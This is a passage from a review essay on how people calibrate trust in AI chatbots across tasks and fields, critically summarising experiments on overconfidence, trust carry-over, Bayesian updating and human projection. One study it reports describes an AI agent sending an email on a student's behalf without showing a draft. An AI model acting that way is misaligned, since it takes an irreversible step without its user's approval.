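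The chemistry students judged topics both inside and outside their field, which few studies have asked experts to do. But the researchers had checked the texts for accuracy, so there were no planted errors to test the students' claim that they were harder to mislead. There is also no correct opinion on banning TikTok, so a student who keeps her view after reading five accurate texts may be stubborn or may have had good reasons for it from the beginning.

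### Overestimating a score achieved with ChatGPT

People may also misjudge how well they do with a chatbot's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical-reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. The problems require no knowledge of law. Participants had to send ChatGPT-4o at least one message about each problem before answering.

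Participants who worked with AI scored about 3.5 points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without it, but they also overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 points. The paper gives these differences as roughly three and four points.

| Problems solved out of 20 | Participants' average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
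| People without AI | 11.6 (for themselves) | 9.5 (the earlier study) |

The participants overestimated ChatGPT's performance at least as much as they overestimated their own scores with its help. A few impossible answers above 20 probably raised their average estimate for ChatGPT a little, but many participants clearly thought it was better at these problems than it was. They may therefore have mainly trusted the chatbot too much rather than overrated their own reasoning.

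In the second experiment, 452 participants worked either with or without ChatGPT and could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Those with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and those without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by similar amounts, so this comparison does not show that it made people more overconfident. The title of Aalto University's article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore too strong. A statistical model in the first experiment did estimate a larger bias with AI, but it relied on a comparison with the earlier study.

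Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were right. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. When one right and one wrong answer from the same participant were compared, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With such a small difference, people can't easily use their confidence to decide which answers to check.

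The experiment also measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which participants described their own abilities. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so claimed understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire's two other scales, on critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had no clear relationship with overestimation.

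In Aalto's article, the researcher Robin Welsch says that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". A weak correlation on one of three scales does not establish this. People who rate themselves highly on a questionnaire may simply rate themselves highly on a test too, just as people who thought they knew finance claimed to know invented financial terms. Knowledge of AI may still help people choose answers, as it seemed to in the study by Yazan and colleagues, but not help them judge how well they did.

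### Whether confidence spreads to another field

None of these experiments shows that confidence gained in one field makes people more confident in another. The finance experiment covered only personal finance, and the Aalto experiments used one kind of reasoning problem and no specialists. The chemistry students judged topics in two areas, but the results do not show whether confidence in chemistry affected their views on anything else. Only Atir and colleagues directly compared overclaiming across subjects, and they found that people overclaimed more in subjects they thought they knew more about. Pauling's confidence about vitamin C suggests that some experts do carry confidence from one field into another, but it is a single case.

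A chatbot's confidence may also make its user more confident. Koch describes *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone. A lawyer who reads many confident answers about medicine might therefore begin to feel more competent in medicine, even if her legal expertise plays no part in that feeling.

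Researchers could adapt the geography quiz to test whether expertise has this effect. They could give lawyers either an easy or a difficult law quiz, then ask them how much they know about medicine and which drugs they recognise from a list that includes invented names. If confidence spreads, lawyers who took the easy quiz should rate their medical knowledge higher and claim to recognise more invented drugs. A third group could take an easy quiz about sport, to check whether success on any quiz makes people feel knowledgeable.

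All three groups would then answer questions about drugs before seeing a chatbot's answers, some right and some wrong, and would accept, reject or look up each one. If the lawyers who took the easy law quiz rejected more right answers in favour of their own, they would be overrating their medical knowledge. Accepting more wrong answers without looking them up would more likely mean that they were overrating their ability to check the chatbot.

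## Experiments on whether trust carries over from one task to the next

When a lawyer asks a chatbot about drugs, she already has an opinion of the chatbot as well as of herself. Researchers can study how opinions of an AI system carry over between tasks by having the same people use it for one task and then another, and asking them along the way how accurate they think it is.

### One assistant, three tasks

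In the most detailed experiment of this kind, Biswas and colleagues gave 240 adults in the United States ten questions in each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200 decisions. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. A single AI assistant seemed to help with all three tasks, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

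At the start of each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of doing it correctly and how likely the AI was to get the next question right. For each question, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. After each choice, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and gave both ratings again. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

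People whose last rating of the AI in one task was 10 points higher gave it a first rating 3 to 4 points higher in the next task. If people had judged the AI afresh each time, their first rating would not have depended on their last rating in the task before.

Part of this link may reflect people's general attitudes toward machines rather than carry-over. Someone who thinks well of machines in general will rate the assistant highly in every task, even if nothing she learns in one task affects her view in the next. These differences between people were large, and each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. The paper's appendix has further analyses that help separate the two explanations.

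| What differed before the new task | Difference in starting belief |
|---|---|
| Final belief 10 points higher, simple regression | +4.3 |
| Final belief 10 points higher, main model, which partly allows for lasting differences between people | +3.0 |
| Final belief 10 points higher, comparing each person only with herself | +0.4 (not significant) |
| AI's actual accuracy 10 points higher in the previous task | +0.9 |

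The estimate in the third row suggests that most of the link comes from differences between people, but it is probably too low because it uses only two starting beliefs per person. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high opinion of the AI will tend to finish it with a high opinion too. The analysis then uses that final belief to predict a change from her high starting point, which pushes the estimate down.

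The last row is the most reliable because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks. People who had just finished the picture task, where the AI was right 90% of the time, started the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than people who had just finished the grammar task, where it was right 30% of the time. Experience with one task therefore did change expectations about another, but by much less than the 60-point difference in accuracy. Accuracy may not explain the whole effect, because the AI was always best with pictures and worst with grammar. Some participants may simply have found it more impressive that a machine could answer questions about photographs.

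### Whether carry-over was a mistake

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, on the grounds that the three tasks are unrelated. But participants saw one system doing all three tasks and could not know how its accuracies were related. As in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the right amount of carry-over depends on how well accuracy on one task predicts accuracy on another. Participants also had little else to go on. Once the researchers took final beliefs into account, starting beliefs were about the same for all three tasks, which suggests that people did not arrive with firm ideas about what an AI does well.

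In this experiment, carrying trust forward made people's expectations less accurate because the researchers assigned each participant every accuracy level exactly once. A task with high accuracy was therefore followed, on average, by one with lower accuracy.

| Accuracy in the first task | Possible accuracies in the second | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% or 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 30% or 90% | 60% |
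| 90% | 30% or 60% | 45% |

A participant who knew the design would have lowered her expectation by 5 points for every 10 points of accuracy she had just seen. No ordinary chatbot works this way. The grammar task was also odd because it had only two possible answers, so an assistant that was right 30% of the time did worse than chance. A participant could have been right 70% of the time by always choosing the opposite of its answer.

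The experiment gives good evidence that people carry beliefs from one task to the next, but little evidence about whether they do so too much. Testing that would require data on how accurate real chatbots are in different fields, so that researchers could compare how much people carry over with how closely accuracy in one field correlates with accuracy in another.

### Moving half as far as Bayes' rule

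The researchers also tested how quickly people learned within a task. Before the first question, they asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. A person with a firm opinion will give two similar numbers. If b⁺ and b⁻ are these two beliefs, written as proportions, then the strength of her opinion is

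n = 1 / (b⁺ − b⁻) − 1

and the change that Bayes' rule prescribes after answer number t is

change = (result − current belief) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take someone who thinks the AI has a 0.70 chance of being right, and says this would become 0.73 after a right answer and 0.63 after a wrong one. Her n is 9, as if she had already seen nine answers. When the first answer is wrong, her belief should fall by 0.70/10, to 0.63.

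Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark prescribed, so this person would typically have ended up between 0.66 and 0.67. The estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 of the prescribed step, depending on how strictly the researchers excluded answers that made no sense, such as saying that a belief would rise after a mistake. Since the benchmark comes from people's own forecasts, participants changed their minds less than they had said they would. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because people's answers to hypothetical questions are noisy, and noise in a predictor makes its effect look smaller than it is.

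If people do learn this slowly, they will take longer to correct a wrong expectation they bring into a new task. That would matter more to a lawyer who asks a chatbot two questions about drugs than to one who asks two hundred.

### Did self-confidence matter?

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people's self-confidence affected how often they let the AI answer. According to the abstract, greater self-confidence made people delegate less when their beliefs about the AI were held constant. According to the introduction, it had no effect once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. The results tables support the abstract.

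| Ten points higher | Change in the odds of letting the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence, considered alone | −11% |
| Self-confidence, with belief in the AI held constant | −14% |
| Belief in the AI, with self-confidence held constant | +21% |
| Self-confidence before the first question of a task | −2% (not significant) |

The last estimate is too imprecise to show that confidence was irrelevant at the start, because it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 10%.

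Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI matters more than self-confidence, but the difference is modest, and the two could be equally important given the margins of error. Based on the factory research on trust and self-confidence, one would expect the two to have equal and opposite effects. The evidence is correlational because the researchers did not manipulate anyone's confidence.

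Participants who scored higher on AI literacy started each task with slightly more trust in the assistant, but they were not clearly more or less likely to let it answer.

### Robots, and which tasks seem alike

Earlier work on robots suggests that how much trust carries over depends on how similar two tasks seem. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), which extends a 2018 conference paper, Soh, Xie and colleagues studied 32 people in two settings, one with a real robot that picked up objects and moved around a room, and one with a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through traffic. Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then watched the machine either succeed at two tasks or fail at two, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted it to do other tasks they had not seen it attempt.

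After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it for an unseen task of the same type differed by 0.28 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched. For a task of a different type, the difference was 1.78 points. Someone who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it to pick up a can, but was less sure that it could find its way to the door. Trust in the other type of task also changed after the demonstrations, but by less.

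Task difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. After watching the car succeed at a hard task, people extended much of their trust to easier tasks (a distance of 1.25 points). Trust gained from watching it succeed at an easy task carried over less to harder ones (a distance of 2.43 points). Distrust after a failure seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, though this result could be due to chance.

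If trust in chatbots also carries over from difficult tasks to easier ones, a lawyer who has watched a chatbot handle a difficult contract will readily trust it with a question she thinks is easy. A question about her father's ibuprofen may seem easy to her precisely because she knows no pharmacology. Soh and colleagues asked about trust in robots doing physical tasks, which are visibly different from each other, whereas a chatbot answers questions on law and medicine in the same window and style. Their results therefore cannot show how similar two subjects seem to someone typing questions into a chatbot.

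### Errors that spread to other systems and languages

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, used a survey-based experiment with several tasks, each involving an algorithm. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to a loss of "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly the belief that people and AI can do good work together.

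This differs from the factory research that Lee and See reviewed, where a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. This may be because the operators could watch each controller at work, while people who meet several unfamiliar algorithms in one survey have less information to tell them apart. If Richardson and colleagues are right, the lawyer might even come to distrust a specialised medical tool because a general chatbot had handled contracts badly.

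In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) found carry-over in a more natural task. Participants wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with a writing assistant that was expected to be weaker in Spanish. Those who started in Spanish used the assistant less when they moved on to English. There was also moderate evidence that those who started in English used it more in Spanish. Tiredness can't easily explain both results, because it should have reduced use of the assistant in the second language, whichever language came first.

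The participants in this experiment had to judge for themselves how good the assistant's writing was, as experts do in their own field. But they could read and write both languages, so neither was really an outside field. Readers donated about as much whichever order the writers had followed, so the carry-over did no measurable harm.

### Students whose trust depended on the task

An experiment with an AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. Each student completed five tasks and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

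| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent about equally on four tasks and much less on the email, which it sent without showing them a draft. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to each task rather than trusting the agent equally on everything. They say trust dropped because an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. However, the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so they may have trusted the agent less partly because they thought it had done worse work.

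These findings are compatible with carry-over because Pochampally and colleagues compared average trust ratings between tasks, whereas Biswas and colleagues examined whether a person's belief in one task predicted her belief in the next. Suppose one student rates her trust at 4.5 for finding a file and 3.7 for sending an email, while another gives 3.5 and 2.7. Both trust the agent less with email, so trust depends on the task. But the first student trusts it more on both, so her rating on one task helps predict her rating on the other.

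*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that they trusted ChatGPT more for coding than for explaining things or finding references. But students who trusted it more on particular tasks, especially factual or demanding ones, also tended to trust it more overall.

The two experiments also measured different things. Biswas and colleagues asked how likely the AI was to be right, while Pochampally and colleagues asked about trust in an agent that could do something the student didn't want. The results suggest that people may carry over their view of an agent's competence but decide separately how much freedom to give it for each kind of action. The lawyer could likewise believe that a chatbot is as good at medicine as at law and still refuse to act on its medical advice without a second opinion, because a mistake could harm her father.

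### Expertise that takes a few minutes to acquire

The participants in the experiments so far were not chosen for knowing one task better than another. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) created that difference in the laboratory. Its 611 participants played farmers predicting how much water two fictional crops would need. For one crop, the researchers gave them a simple rule that allowed fairly accurate predictions. For the other, harder crop, participants had to work out their own rule from experience. They could leave each prediction to an AI system, which either made the best possible forecasts for both crops or made systematic errors on one.

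The errors had opposite effects depending on where they occurred:

- When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people relied on it less for the crop they understood, although its forecasts there were as good as ever.
- When the AI made errors on the crop they understood, people relied on it more for the hard crop, at least in some conditions.

The second result is closest to the lawyer's case, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if scepticism carried over. One possible explanation is that an AI that does badly on an easy task looks better by contrast on a hard one. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that errors in one task reduce reliance in another, but that is only half of what the experiment found.

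Knowing the rule also seems to have helped people respond sensibly to the AI's errors. On the crop they understood, people who could do better than the faulty AI cut back on using it. On the hard crop, everyone cut back, including people who would have done better to keep relying on it.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues that had the opposite result. People classified familiar and unfamiliar things with an AI's help, and they adjusted their trust in it on the unfamiliar items according to how well it had done on the familiar ones, so scepticism from errors on familiar items did carry over. The two experiments differ in their tasks and in what they measured, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

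### The missing test with real experts

No published experiment was found that tests the same professionals with the same chatbot both inside and outside their own field. Pareek and colleagues used a similar design, but with a classification task rather than a chatbot's answers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, chemistry students judged texts that contained no planted errors.

Testing whether trust carries over requires giving the same people tasks in different fields. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) instead applied the same measures to non-experts judging art and professionals judging skin lesions. Misleading AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the art task and by 7 in dermatology. The dermatologists' smaller loss seems to reflect stubbornness more than expertise. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer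 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the people judging art. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 15% of the time, compared with 33%. Neither group followed right advice more readily than wrong advice. Because both the people and the tasks differed, the study cannot show how the dermatologists would have judged the art.

### Why feedback is not the same as expertise

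Biswas and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question. This let them measure learning precisely, but it also removed the main difference between a person's own field and an outside one. Their participants learned of every error in every task, whereas a lawyer learns of most errors in law but very few in medicine.

An expert can also use her knowledge before she acts. If she sees that a chatbot has misstated the test for breach of contract, she can reject that answer, whereas a participant who gets feedback after making a choice can use it only for later choices. The expert also often knows what kind of mistake the chatbot made, which helps her decide how much to trust it on the next task, while a participant who sees only that the AI was wrong lacks that information.

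The lack of feedback outside the home field also affects how long carried-over scepticism lasts. In an invented example, suppose bad experiences in law have lowered the lawyer's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on drugs from 85% to 79%, and she holds this estimate as firmly as if it rested on 20 answers. She then asks ten questions about drugs, and the chatbot gets four wrong.

| What she learns about the ten answers | Her new estimate |
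|---|---|
| Someone tells her which four were wrong | 73% |
| She notices no errors | 86% |

Her estimate moves towards the chatbot's true accuracy when she gets feedback, but without it, ten fluent answers are enough to remove the caution she brought from law. If she updated at half the Bayesian rate, she would lose that caution more slowly, but her estimate would still move in the wrong direction. Experiments that give feedback in both tasks can't detect this effect.

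Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call a mistake "blatant" if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. Across four experiments, people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make blatant mistakes. In the first experiment, increasing participants' expertise weakened this effect. A lawyer who asks a chatbot medical questions may notice almost only blatant mistakes, so her trust in its answers could depend on whether it ever says something absurd, and hardly at all on how often it is subtly wrong.

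## How people guess a model's abilities from the answers they have seen

A lawyer who has watched a chatbot answer ten contract questions has to judge from those answers how well it will answer a question about drugs. If a human adviser explained a difficult point correctly, she could assume the adviser could also explain a simple one. This assumption is less safe with language models, which fail at some things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at others people find hard. Researchers call this uneven ability the "jagged frontier", a term from an experiment with management consultants.

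Biswas and colleagues measured how much people's beliefs about an AI carried over from one task to the next. Other researchers have studied when people treat a model's answer to one question as evidence of how it will answer another, and whether they are right to do so.

### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this inference with what they call the "human generalization function". If b(x) is a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′) is her belief after she has seen its answer to a different question, x′, then

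change in belief = b(x | x′) − b(x)

If the change is zero, she considers the first answer irrelevant to the second question.

To measure these changes, the researchers asked people online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses. The 16,347 questions came from 79 standard tests for language models, in subjects including law and medicine.

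For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of these as the survey went on. BERT's predictions suggest that people respond more to mistakes than to successes. Across random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief and a 32% chance that a right one would. The true rates may be lower, because BERT was trained on a sample with many belief-changing pairs.

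BERT's predictions also suggest that people consider both subject and difficulty. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's beliefs about whether the model could answer a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change their beliefs about its arithmetic. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour could lower their confidence in the model on a complex chemistry question, but a right answer to the basic question did little to raise it.

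If the lawyer sees contract law and pharmacology as unrelated, a single legal answer may not affect her view of the chatbot's medical answers. But she usually sees many answers, and the survey showed people only one at a time. Changes in her view that are too small to report after one answer could add up over fifty.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether these inferences predict people's answers better than language models' answers. In a small experiment with 585 pairs of questions on school chemistry and logic puzzles, participants knew that the answers came from either a person or an AI but not which, so they could not adjust their reasoning to the source. Their confident predictions, of both right and wrong answers, came true more often for people than for language models.

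This result covers only two kinds of question, and 15 people supplied the human answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) cite the paper as showing that people predict human performance well and language models' performance poorly, a broader claim than this experiment can support.

Poor inferences can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get correct answers. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics, she will also give it single-variable calculus, which it gets wrong.

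The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models from 2023 or earlier with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The scores in the second comparison were very close, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. They imply that people would give any of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of success on questions it got wrong, and that the figure for GPT-4 would be only about two points higher than for the best-matched model.

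### One ability or several

A lawyer who has seen a chatbot answer legal questions can infer more about its medical ability if they think it has one general ability than if they think it has a separate ability in each subject. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of inference with 203 online workers in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of the workers then saw the actual scores.

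The researchers analysed these estimates with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate how able a student is from how hard a test is. In simplified form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, or about 9 questions out of 12. Exam designers estimate students' abilities from their scores. Kelly and colleagues instead used the scores people expected a teammate to get to estimate how able people believed the teammate was. They compared a version with one ability for all topics to a version with a separate ability for each topic, and estimated how closely those separate abilities were correlated.

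The version with four abilities predicted people's later estimates better, so participants recognised that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. However, they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar for both. A participant who saw the AI do badly on cities would therefore tend to expect less of it in mathematics too.

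This can mislead people, as it did the participants with a low-scoring AI. After the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had been too low on average. By the last round, they saw some differences between topics, but these were much smaller than the differences in the scores they had been shown.

Participants also expected too much of the AI overall. Those who saw no scores expected it to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, compared with 0.8 more for a human teammate. After 16 rounds of feedback, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above a person who had done equally well.

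The experiment does not show that people would be wrong to expect a real chatbot's abilities to be correlated across topics. To match the AI's scores to a person's, the researchers chose a language model separately for each topic from versions of UnifiedQA and GPT-3, so the "AI system" could be several models presented as one, with strengths and weaknesses copied from people. It is reasonable to start by expecting a single model to be fairly consistent, though these participants were slow to give up that expectation. They were not experts, and Kelly and colleagues call for tests with experts who regularly work with AI.

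### Hard successes and easy failures

If a chatbot has one general ability, some answers reveal more about that ability than others. Suppose the lawyer thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong in every subject (ability 2) or weak in every subject (ability 0). She sees it answer one legal question, which is either easy (difficulty −1) or hard (difficulty 2). Bayes' rule and the formula above give these results.

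| What she sees | Chance that the chatbot is strong | Expected success on an easy drug question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 84% |
| A right answer to an easy legal question | 57% | 86% |
| A right answer to a hard legal question | 81% | 91% |
| A wrong answer to a hard legal question | 36% | 81% |
| A wrong answer to an easy legal question | 15% | 76% |

A user changes her mind about a chatbot's ability most when it passes a hard question or fails an easy one, because she least expects those results. This reasoning is sound only if questions that are hard for people are also hard for the chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people wrongly assume this, and call the mistake human projection.

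They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. Its accuracy was almost unrelated to difficulty, as it failed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

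In the first experiment, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, and 222 others estimated a random person's chance. When the share of adults who got a problem wrong rose by 10 percentage points, participants' estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6 to 7 points for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

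Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem and revised their estimate for a hard one. The paper's regression results imply that a success on a very hard problem raised their estimates by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

In Zaino's interview *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms*, Raux says people overreact when a chatbot solves a hard problem or fails an easy one. That is fair for ChatGPT 3.5 on these problems, because how hard people found a problem did not predict whether the model would get it right. The same reaction could be sensible for a model that makes more mistakes on problems people find hard.

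Kelly's results partly support the idea of projection. For people who saw no scores, the explanation that best fitted their views of the AI was that they assumed it would find the same questions hard as they did. Once people saw its scores, an explanation in which they judged difficulty separately for the AI fitted slightly better. Feedback may therefore weaken projection, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot about drugs does not usually get any.

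Even with feedback, projection can lead people to use an AI for the wrong tasks. In a second experiment, 117 participants gave 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both grade-school and high-school problems, while people were right 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% on high-school problems, so the best policy was to use the AI only for high-school problems. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both kinds when it was called Morgan and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

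Participants with the black box also chose the best policy more often (73% compared with 55%). An earlier version of the experiment, with 309 people, confirmed that fewer participants with the black box used it for everything, but did not confirm that more of them chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that many participants in the earlier version had misjudged how hard the two kinds of problem were for people. A lawyer is likely to misjudge how hard questions about drugs are for people, too.

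A field experiment with a real chatbot shows that people also judge mistakes by how human they seem. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some errors were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable error than advice on the best brand of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger errors lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other parents did. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other parents.

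A lawyer could spot such a blatant mistake even in a reply about ibuprofen, and these parents' reactions suggest that she could then trust the chatbot much less, even if it is usually right about drugs.

### A prediction that failed

If people treat failures on easy tasks as especially revealing, they should be less willing to use an AI that fails on easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

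Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The best strategy under these rules is to bid what the chance is worth, so a bid of $0.27 suggests that a participant expected to succeed about 54% of the time.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
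|---|---|
| One error | $0.27 |
| Three errors | $0.24 |
| Five errors | $0.21 |
| Errors on simple diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors lowered bids, as the researchers had predicted. But errors on simple diagrams did not lower them significantly more than errors on complex ones.

Anthis and colleagues explain this with two ideas, alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. People rely on a pocket calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know exactly what it does. In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams were poorly aligned with expectations, but both patterns of errors were easy to see, so participants may have felt equally sure of what the tool could do in either case and bid accordingly.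 The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results. To test it, they propose making errors harder to predict, for instance by having the tool fail when a label contains an unusual character. They expect this to reduce reliance more than failures on easy tasks do.

The result may also conflict less with Dreyfuss and Raux than it seems to. In their experiment, the difficulty of a failed problem changed expectations by only about 5 points. With a $0.50 reward, a change of that size would lower a bid by 2.5 cents, which is within the bidding experiment's margin of error. Average bids could also hide a real reaction, because a participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones without changing her average.

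Two other results suggest that difficulty mattered somewhat. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on complex diagrams did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors also bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. The first result may matter more for the lawyer, because her general opinion of AI could affect how she treats its answers about medicine even if her opinion of its legal work stays the same.

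*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) did find that people judge an AI more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. Participants rated AI systems that looked for people near a train. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see. However, participants were rating what the AI had just done, not predicting what it would do next or deciding whether to use it.

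He and colleagues found projection with a newer model, GPT-4o, though on economic choices, which often have no right answer. They asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, for instance between a safe reward and a larger but riskier one. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict the choice they had made themselves, and those with more experience of AI did so about as much as the rest. If this also holds for legal judgement, a lawyer may assume that a chatbot weighs a case as she would.

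### What an expert might conclude from a hard question

None of these experiments tested experts, so the following is an inference. Suppose the lawyer asks a chatbot a difficult question about when a court will refuse to enforce a penalty clause. If it answers correctly, she will probably be impressed, because she knows how many lawyers get this wrong. In the example with strong and weak chatbots, one such answer raised her estimate of the chatbot's chance of getting an easy drug question right from 84% to 91%. But if the chatbot resembled the AI in the delegation experiment, which was right 66% of the time regardless of difficulty, she would have learned nothing from its legal answer about how well it handles easy medical questions.

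If the chatbot fails the hard question, she can excuse it as a mistake a good lawyer might make, so her expectation in the example falls only to 81%. Testing a chatbot on hard questions could therefore make an expert too trusting elsewhere, particularly if it answers more of them correctly than she expected.

Her expertise could also have the opposite effect. Many questions that most people find hard are elementary to a lawyer, such as whether a contract has to be in writing. If the chatbot gets one wrong, she may lower her opinion of it more than a layperson would, because she considers the question easy. Experts might then be more sceptical of the chatbot outside their field than other people who saw the same mistake. The mathematics experiments can't settle this, because Dreyfuss and Raux measured difficulty by how the general public performed, not by how hard each participant found a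 problem.

In medicine, she cannot reliably tell which questions are hard. She also will not see the kind of clear error pattern that the participants who watched the diagrams saw, so if she feels certain about what the chatbot can do, it may only be because she has missed its errors.

The models in these experiments are all older than today's leading ones, and people's expectations have probably also changed since early 2023. If newer models correctly answer nearly every hard question an expert can think of, she will see more of the kind of answer that raised trust most in the mathematics experiment. The models may still make mistakes she would not expect from a person who could answer those questions, such as GPT-5's error about the height of Mount Everest.

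## Field experiments with professionals working outside their occupation

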